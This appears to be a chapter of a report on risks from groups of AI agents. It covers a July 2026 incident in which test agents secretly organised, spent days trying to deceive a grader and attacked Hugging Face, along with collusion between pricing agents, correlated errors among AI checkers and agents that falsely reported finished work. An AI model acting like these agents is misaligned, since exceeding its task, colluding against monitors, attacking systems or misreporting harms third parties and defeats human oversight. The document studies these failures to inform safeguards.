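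Varied behaviour can also serve a stable goal. A system with the goal of avoiding shutdown might deceive an engineer in one attempt and copy itself in another. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied, so these two plans would count as different even though they serve the same goal.

Error-incoherence also measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. If an improved model cuts bias² from 400 to 100 and variance from 400 to 200, its incoherence rises from 50 to 67 per cent although it has become more reliable. The remaining bias could still be dangerous if the model had much more power to act on it.

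Hägele and colleagues raise what may be the most important limitation of their work. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they do not think the training seriously rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does, they worry that a capable model would pursue the wrong objective consistently, and that this consistent error would come to make up most of the total error. The firm that scores its repair service on how rarely customers complain has set this kind of wrong objective.

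The study is therefore good evidence that long tasks make general-purpose models, at least those from 2025, behave more randomly. It is weaker evidence that groups of agents cannot stick to a goal, because groups can average their members' answers, check them and retry.

### How much coherence coordinated harm requires

A group can do planned harm without having perfectly consistent preferences or being an agent in List's full sense. But it needs an aim that its members share for as long as the plan lasts, a division of labour that combines their actions toward that aim, and a way to recover when something goes wrong. Uncoordinated harm, such as the 2010 market crash, requires none of these.

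The shared aim can be narrow and temporary. Agents that disagree about everything else could still cooperate to disable a monitor that limits them all. A malicious person, an orchestrator or a voting procedure could supply the aim. Separate agents can also organise themselves, as they did in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But the aim has to last long enough for the group to carry it out, which it wouldn't if the group reversed its decision at every vote.

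Division of labour matters because separate harmful acts often cancel out. If the city's bidding service buys 60 megawatts too little, the battery service may cover the gap. To cause a blackout, the bidding service would have to buy too little on an evening when the batteries were empty. Riedl's agents faced a harmless version of this problem, in which they needed complementary behaviour as well as a shared objective.

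Recovery matters most in long plans. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so independently of the others. The whole plan succeeds with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the group can notice a failed step and try it once more with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. The plan's chance of success rises to

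0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

A group of unreliable agents can therefore carry out a long plan quite reliably if it can detect its own failures and has time to retry. For the same reason, defenders benefit from making failures final, for example by locking an account after the first suspicious attempt.

Narrowness helps most in preventing a group from recovering after engineers disable one of its members. If they disable the city's battery service, the parts buyer cannot take over its role, even if the two shared an aim. By contrast, when one copy of a general-purpose model is disabled, another copy with the same access can continue its work.

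## The Hugging Face incident: separate agents that organised themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared channel. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that no person had ordered.

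*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the incident. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long to read, so they had AI agents search them. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in its analysis and expect others remain, so many of their figures are estimates.

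### How a request for help became a group

Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. The makers of the test had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw gave no access to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that others were working in parallel and left a message asking them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

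Other agents had started a separate message board about five hours earlier, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. OpenAI later found that its models had been leaving one another notes during training since May. In early July the company had wiped an earlier board while repairing the system that held it, but the people leading the repair didn't realise what the board was. Since agents invented such boards several times, the incident probably did not depend on one unusual agent.

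Most of the agents on the main board had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief, based on the test's published description, that a grader would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to deceive the grader.

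### Leaders that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and this successor began to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent two days later, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

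The successor was an orchestrator but not a unified planner. Many agents were already working on ways to deceive the grader before the successor arrived, other agents gave most of the assignments, and the successor played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. The group had leaders, but no single process set its goal or directed all its members, and no person had designed the leaders' roles.

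The agents also developed rules for working together. They posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to object to a plan, and they named an "owner" for shared work. Once, an owner stopped responding and the file it looked after disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to do so. The teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

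Some customs spread by imitation. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, set one up because the board had become too crowded. Others copied this one, and by 13 July the investigators could identify more than 19,000 messages that used a mailbox. That day, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures so that readers could check who had written a message. At least 19 agents adopted the practice.

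### Why some agents gave up their own chances

In the example of the ten firms, each firm gained by leaving the costs to the others. The agents could have done the same by using one another's discoveries and contributing nothing, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing but might teach the others something.

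In several of these experiments, the agents tried to find out how the test was scored. An agent could not learn this alone, because it stopped running once it submitted its answer. So the successor assigned some agents to recruit others whose budgets had nearly run out. In a different experiment, one volunteer never reported back, and the rest warned everyone not to repeat what it had tried.

The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early. Suppose such an agent puts its chance of passing at 1 in 100, and its experiment has a 1 in 10 chance of helping 50 others pass. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 expected passes and gains the group 5, so it would need to care only slightly about the others to accept.

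Agents with more to lose were more reluctant. The agent that first proposed the scoring experiments prepared one of its own but removed it minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated that the experiment had less than a 5 per cent chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its task. But group pressure could outweigh such doubts. Another agent, which still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, agreed to end its run early after others urged it to.

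This cooperation contrasts with the sabotage in Anthropic's server experiment. The tasks may explain much of the difference. Anthropic's agents had incompatible assignments, while the ExploitGym agents could all pass at once, and a general way to pass would have helped all of them. But the models came from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks.

### From the message board to the attack

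The founder of the board had suggested that data at Hugging Face might contain clues about the test. On 10 July an agent gained access to accounts there and told the others. Early the next morning the same agent got further into the company's systems, another confirmed the result, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join. OpenAI reports that by the time the attack ended, agents had run code on dozens of production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

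Most agents appear to have seen the same opportunity and joined the attack on their own initiative. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could give more than one reason, and 97 wanted information about the scoring. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. After joining, agents specialised in different parts of the attack, and new coordinators handed out the work.

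Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. This shows that an existing group could change direction quickly, but not how readily a typical agent would join one. Most agents in the test never used the board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation points out that those that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

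Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another that paused because it thought the next step would do unauthorised harm. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent went ahead.

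A few agents refused to take part. Agents could also restrain each other over specific actions. When one asked permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. But these objections did not stop the attack. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### Where the group fell short

The agents often got in one another's way. One complained that its work was being blocked by programs belonging to another agent, which had ignored requests to pause. Another announced a risky plan, gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it, and took the silence as consent. Some agents saw patterns in random-looking system restarts and persuaded others to rush their experiments before an expected restart, which didn't happen.

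By 13 July the group had still not found a general way to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some intermediate results that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. They say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents the analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. The investigators suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

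This is weak evidence that removing the leaders of such a group is enough to disable it. Many ordinary members stopped at the same time, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue because the attack had revealed little about the scoring. The activity also revived. Another coordinator was directing work on 13 July, and a later set of agents found the board and adopted its signatures. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI then stopped the tests and began building a faster way to halt such runs.

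### Did it meet the requirements for coordinated harm?

Coordinated harm requires an aim that lasts as long as the plan, a division of labour that serves that aim, and a way to recover from setbacks. The agents' aim lasted for days. It began as the task OpenAI had given each of them, so this is not a clear case of a group pursuing a goal that no member has. It's also doubtful that the agents formed a group agent in List's sense, because their individual aims explain most of what they did together. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to seek access and credentials for the collective.

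Despite the conflicts, the agents divided the work well enough to carry out a complex attack. The founder's work survived because the founder handed its notes to a successor, and other agents could take over an absent owner's job. Losing many agents at once was much harder to overcome, at least in the short run.

The incident also exposes a weakness in the safety case for bounded tasks. Each agent had one flag to find and a limited budget, and its run would end when it submitted an answer. Shah hoped such limits would leave too little time to seize much, but through the board an agent could use access that others had already gained, and pass on its own discoveries before it stopped. Drexler's remedy of starting every task from a saved state also fails if agents can store notes elsewhere for others to find.

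### A product of training?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but its technical report also describes it as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. The report attributes the collaboration partly to training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool, and believes this also taught them to collaborate through improvised channels. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that had also been in training while an earlier message board existed.

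Nobody told the agents to organise during the test, but their training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. The incident is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that any group of capable agents would organise itself. It is still good evidence that agents trained to work in teams may form teams when nobody wants them to.

A similar case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In August 2026, after cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that copies of the model had coordinated across test runs. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the copies also used accounts that other agents had created. The foundation considers this case less serious than OpenAI's. It suspects that Anthropic trains its models for teamwork much as OpenAI does, so the two cases may share a cause.

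### A swarm or a tribe?

The agents sometimes called themselves a swarm. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that they behaved more like a tribe. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, whereas members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and maintain institutions that outlast them. Morris considers tribal behaviour a more powerful form of collective intelligence than swarming, and thinks its parts emerged among the agents in the same order as in human evolution.

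The rules about holds and vetoes, the volunteers and the signatures all fit this description. The rush towards Hugging Face looks more like a swarm, since agents joined within hours of seeing what others had found. Morris says a swarm will follow a few compromised members into danger. The ExploitGym agents shared some of that weakness. One obeyed a sudden "GO" despite its own objection, and another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Morris also calls the behaviour spontaneous, but training probably encouraged it.

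The talk of a collective may have influenced the agents. *The Artificial Self*, a study by Douglas and colleagues, found that language models can change what they identify with during a conversation, and that this affects their behaviour. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that a shared identity could have spread through the message board in this way, perhaps more easily because most of the agents were copies of one model.

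Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* explains that an agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries out that step and adds the result to the next prompt. A message from another agent can enter that prompt like any other text. On this less dramatic description of the incident, the group could redirect a member without changing the model or giving it any lasting loyalty. Researchers could test this by removing the messages partway through a run and checking whether the agent returned to its own task.

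The different descriptions matter because they suggest different remedies. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that aligned agents do not necessarily form an aligned collective. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring home the only catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Bariach and Law therefore want developers to work as hard on the rules and incentives between agents as on each agent's values.

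Like the boats that turned back, the ExploitGym agents that refused to attack did not stop the others. But most of the agents that took part knew the attack was out of bounds, so this was also a failure of individual alignment. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Changing how each agent ran would probably have prevented much of the harm, even without new rules between agents.

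### Would such groups become more ambitious?

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that uncontrolled groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument covers how groups form, how their goals change, and which groups survive.

An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Suppose 900 agents have modest goals and 2 per cent of them get stuck, while 100 have ambitious goals and half of them get stuck. Then 18 modest agents and 50 ambitious ones try to recruit others. Nearly three quarters of the agents trying to form a group are ambitious, although ambitious agents are only a tenth of the population.

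The ExploitGym figures support the first step, since agents with unsolved tasks dominated the board. They don't show that stuck agents are ambitious, because these agents were stuck mostly on tasks that were extremely hard or broken, and they were only trying to pass a test.

Anderson's second claim is more speculative. If members of a group occasionally acquire new goals, those with more ambitious goals will have more reason to seek influence, so ambitious goals should spread further. Anderson acknowledges that the ExploitGym group kept its modest aim. Its methods became more ambitious, as agents moved from asking for hints to attacking another company. That looks more like agents adopting what Bostrom calls instrumental subgoals than changing their ultimate goals. Ambitious proposals can also meet resistance, and Anderson says it is unclear whether they spread more easily than modest ones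 once an agent has made them.

The third claim is that attempts to shut groups down will leave the most persistent and best hidden ones. Anderson points out that OpenAI wiped an early message board and agents later built another. But a new agent founded the main board in July and had to rediscover the idea, so the board did not come from a hardier group that had survived the wipe. Training is a more plausible route, since later models may form groups more readily if they learn from records of such incidents or if training rewards the behaviour again. Anderson does not expect a large effect from this incident alone.

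### How much carries over to narrow services

*Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) compares the incident with Marvin Minsky's theory that intelligence arises when many simple parts, none of which can think, work together. The ExploitGym agents are a poor test of that theory, or of Drexler's original model, because each agent was already capable enough to write software, understand a stranger's message, judge a plan and take over another agent's job.

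The agents also had unusually good conditions for cooperation. Most ran on the same model, and their tasks were so similar that one general solution would have worked for all of them. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

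Few of these conditions apply to the city's battery controller, which can't ask for help or understand a reply. The repair service is more exposed because it reads and writes maintenance records. If the city ran both the repair and buying services on the same general-purpose model, they could use those records to leave each other messages. They would still have less reason to cooperate against the engineers' wishes than the ExploitGym agents did, unless both got stuck on tasks that the same forbidden shortcut would solve.

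## Would the systems check one another or fail together?

If a city's AI repair service wrongly reports that an overheated transformer is safe, a second AI system might catch the mistake. Drexler's safety case relies on such checks because people cannot inspect everything that thousands of services do. But the second system might collude with the first by hiding the fault, because both gain from keeping the transformer in use. It might also make the same mistake, perhaps because both systems learned from the same maintenance records, which would be a correlated failure. Cutting off communication can help prevent collusion, but systems that have never exchanged a message can still share a mistake. Making the systems different helps with both problems.

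### Why Drexler thinks collusion is fragile

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler considers very capable question-answering systems, or "oracles", and assumes that people cannot trust any single one. People could ask several oracles for plans and have others find faults in the plans. Many writers on AI risk expected the oracles to work together to deceive people. Drexler replies that a single honest critic could expose the deception.

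Drexler thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some members refuse. He therefore recommends many systems with different histories, information and objectives, each starting every task without memories of the last. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his later version of the argument, also suggests limiting communication between systems and using auditors and "red teams", which look for weaknesses by attacking a system. He expects developers to want most of these measures anyway, since competing proposals and independent criticism improve the answers.

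Having many critics helps only if the critics differ. Suppose ten critics review a dangerous plan, and one objection is enough to stop it. Each critic has an 80 per cent chance of joining the deception by staying silent. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, it is still 80 per cent.

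People could also reward systems for exposing others. Suppose each conspirator earns 100 points if the deception succeeds, and thinks each of the others has a 95 per cent chance of staying silent. With nine others, staying silent is worth about 63 points (100 × 0.95⁹). With 49 others, it is worth about 8, so a reward of 20 points would make informing the better choice. This works only if the systems want the points and people believe the informer.

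Drexler published the argument again in 2022, and critics answered that superintelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if they all gained from it. The systems might predict one another's choices without exchanging messages, and copies of one model would have little reason to betray each other. Drexler has stressed that his argument does not assume limited intelligence. He wrote in 2019 that a system clever enough to infer that other systems exist would also infer that some of them are competitors and hostile judges. The critics' argument is more convincing for two copies of one model than for a large group of different systems with opposed jobs. The critics also objected that systems built to catch deception have to understand it, which makes them more dangerous if the arrangement fails.

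### Which conditions do current systems meet?

Current AI agents meet Drexler's conditions only in part.

| Condition | Current practice |
|---|---|
| Different origins and training | Often missing. Most prominent agents use one of three model families, and many teams are copies of one model. |
| No shared memory | Mixed. Many sub-agents start afresh, but always-on agents and shared files carry information over. |
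| Competing tasks | Mixed. Some teams include critics, while others train for a single shared reward. |
| Limited communication | Unreliable. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that organised themselves in July 2026. |
| Rewards for exposing others | Apparently rare. Training made one team of specialists less likely to report problems to people. |

The city's five electricity services do better, because they come from different firms and most need to exchange only numbers. But none has the job of exposing the others, and they would lose much of their diversity if every firm switched to the same general-purpose model.

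### Price-fixing without messages

A market with few sellers has nearly all the conditions that Drexler says help collusion, since the sellers compete repeatedly and can see one another's prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or that their rival was a computer. Over 42 runs, they consistently set prices above the competitive level. Instructions that stressed long-run profit produced higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by undercutting a rival. When the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agents set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was part of the cause.

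High prices can last without an agreement because a firm that undercuts the others risks retaliation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a four-firm market in which each firm earns 0.20 a round if all charge the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts the others can earn 0.34 for one round. If the others then cut their prices to the competitive level, every firm earns about 0.08. The undercutter gains 0.14 at first but loses about 0.12 in each round of the price war, so it is worse off after two rounds.

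Anthropic tested the effect of communication on three to eight agents selling goods that cost each of them the same amount. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Banning private messages would not have stopped the collusion, and it would have removed the evidence of an agreement.

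Differences between sellers can weaken collusion, depending on how the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one of them optimised only for the short term, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about past prices. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program cut it to between 2 and 8 per cent. But pairing a large model with a smaller one left it at 21 per cent, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The increase was 36 per cent with three sellers, but only 3 per cent with five.

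Lee tested 11 combinations of models from four companies, running each 20 times. When all four firms in a market ran Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Firms running GPT captured none, but only because they raised prices so far that they lost customers. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Adding Gemini increased it, and only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

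These results support much of Drexler's list of conditions. They also show that ordinary markets often fail to meet those conditions, and that buying from different companies is not enough. The evidence also applies well to narrow services. Fish and colleagues built on earlier experiments in which much simpler pricing programs also learned to keep prices high, though only after long training.

### Five checkers with one blind spot

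Checks can fail just as badly when no system colludes. Suppose five AI systems look for faults in a plan for the grid, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, all five miss a fault with probability

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose half of each system's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. These faults make up 5 per cent of the total and none of the systems can see them, so about one fault in 20 gets through, roughly 5,000 times as many as before.

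Adding checkers beyond the second would hardly help. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker would let through 100, the second about 53 and the third just over 50. Even with fifty more checkers, 50 faults would get through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that each checker removes the faults that are easy to see, so later ones receive mostly faults that they all miss. It also cites a study of 14 models that missed an average of 64.5 per cent of their own errors when checking themselves, although they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source.

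Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that comparing checkers two at a time cannot reveal how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 faults out of 100, and each pair misses 4 of the same faults. All three might miss the same 4 faults, or there might be no fault that all three miss. To find out, engineers have to count the faults that all three miss.

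### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Chen compared the failures of 67 AI models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. Even a detailed statistical model based on every pair of AI models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 per cent. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so the true figure could be lower than 5.2 per cent.

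Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If they had erred independently, this would have happened less than once. Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

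effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges could not raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. People often disagreed about the sentences too, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

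Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

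An AI judge can overrate models that make the same mistakes it does. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges, and all of them favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41 on a multiple-choice version of the test. This may happen because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

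Agents with similar habits tend to act alike as well as answer alike. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model on the same game project, 18 of them chose the same name for their first code branch. In another test, agents could build anything impressive and discuss their plans, but more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered their scores. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, though less than people would.

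Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-purpose language models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but if the remaining mistakes overlap more, other models will be less likely to catch them. Narrow services that different firms train for different jobs probably make fewer of the same mistakes. But they can still share inputs, and an error in the city's demand forecast could lead all five services to make mistakes, however differently the firms built them.

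### Groups that overlook the member who is right

A group of systems may fail to act on a fault that one of them detects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted those that were right.

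Discussion doesn't always solve the problem. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and all the facts together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and give too little weight to the rest.

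Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter could let a single liar mislead them. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody told it to look for them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. Newer models did better, so some of this weakness may disappear. Until it does, Drexler's honest critic might speak up without affecting what the other systems decide.

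### What deliberate diversity can restore

People could choose checkers that are likely to fail in different ways. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured what share of the defects reported by two reviewers appeared in both reviews. The overlap was 52.2 per cent when both reviewers used the same model and between 37 and 46 per cent when they used different models. If each reviewer reports 20 defects, two reviews by one model yield about 26 distinct defects, and reviews by two different models yield between 27 and 29, which is a small gain. Chen also found that a mix of different models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were equally good.

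The quality of the checkers often matters more than their variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers miss the same fault:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 10 per cent of faults, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of faults that both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving both miss rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 cuts that share to 2.0 per cent.

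Those two values of ρ come from the study, in which 15 models judged whether claims were true. The higher value is for pairs of models from the same family and the lower is for pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs to 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs. With another method, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

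Pairing a checker with a different model can be worse than pairing it with a copy of itself if the different model is much weaker. Suppose the city's best checker misses 5 per cent of faults, and its misses correlate at 0.8 with those of a second copy. About 4.1 per cent of faults get past both. Replacing the copy with a different model that misses 15 per cent, with a correlation of 0.3, lowers that figure to 3.1 per cent. But if the different model misses 30 per cent, with the same correlation, 4.5 per cent of faults get past both, and the city would do better to keep the copy.

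Buying a system from another company may not provide much diversity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping text, build on common models and use the same tests. It reports that combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent, and recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes.

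A checker of an entirely different kind could help more. To check the repair service's report, the city could use a simple program that enforces a temperature limit, a physical simulation of the transformer, or an engineer with a thermal camera. None of these would misread a maintenance record the way a language model might. This is a good reason to keep some narrow systems even if general models do most of the work. However, a temperature limit is not enough to evaluate a plan for the whole grid.

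Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. For example, they ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72, and then whether it is smaller. Both statements can't be true, so if both models accept both, they share an error. In their tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, and this method could prove that at least 11 per cent were. It cannot detect an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

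Diverse checkers also raise more false alarms than copies do. Suppose any of the city's five checkers can stop a plan, and each objects to 5 per cent of good plans. If they are copies that object to the same plans, the city delays 5 per cent of its good plans. If their objections are independent, it delays 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Engineers would have to review all the delayed plans, and to save time the city might let the checkers decide by majority vote instead. A checker that was alone in finding a real fault could then be outvoted.

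## Can people steer or stop a system with no centre?

A checker that finds a fault in the plan for the grid is useful only if someone can act on the warning. People have to see what the whole system is doing, identify who is responsible for a bad outcome, correct its cause, and stop the system if correction would take too long. For a single agent, these tasks involve one machine and usually one company. People can do much of the same work service by service in a system of many bounded services, but controlling every service may not give them control of the whole system.

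### Seeing what the whole system is doing

Bounded services are easy to inspect where they connect. In the city, for example, the engineers can store every offer the bidding service makes and compare it with the power delivered.

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of services, from 10 pairs among five services to 1,225 among fifty. But according to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), existing methods for monitoring and restricting agents each deal with a single turn or a single agent, and none sets conditions that a whole chain of agents must meet. Tests before release have a similar gap. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation found only two kinds of multi-agent test in the reports that AI companies publish with new models: a set of basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses.

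Engineers who save time by checking only the cases where the services disagree can miss many errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* cites a study of three agents doing triage in which 57.2 per cent of the errors occurred while the agents agreed. People can also divide harmful work into pieces that each look harmless. The Cooperative AI Foundation says hackers did this in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

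Agents' own reports are not a reliable substitute for inspection. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted use of their own virtual computers. They were spread over two servers on the messaging service Discord, where they could talk to their owners, other people and one another. For two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers tried to make them fail. In several of the eleven cases described, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of its computer showed that it had not.

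An independent measurement of the result avoids this problem, and electricity grids have a very good one. The frequency of a grid's alternating current falls whenever customers use more power than generators supply, so one meter shows whether the whole system is in balance, whatever the services report. The meter would not show that the repair service was neglecting some districts, though, and most office work has no comparable measurement.

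### Working out who was responsible

In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher kept pressing and twice confirmed the request, Ash reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail.

The researcher had asked for the deletion, the owner had given Ash the power to do the damage, other people had written the agent software, and a company had trained the model. Shapira and colleagues leave open which of them should be held responsible. They designed their study to find out what could go wrong, so it gives little evidence of how often it does. They also ignored the software's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study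 is better evidence about confusion over who has authority than about agents organising themselves.

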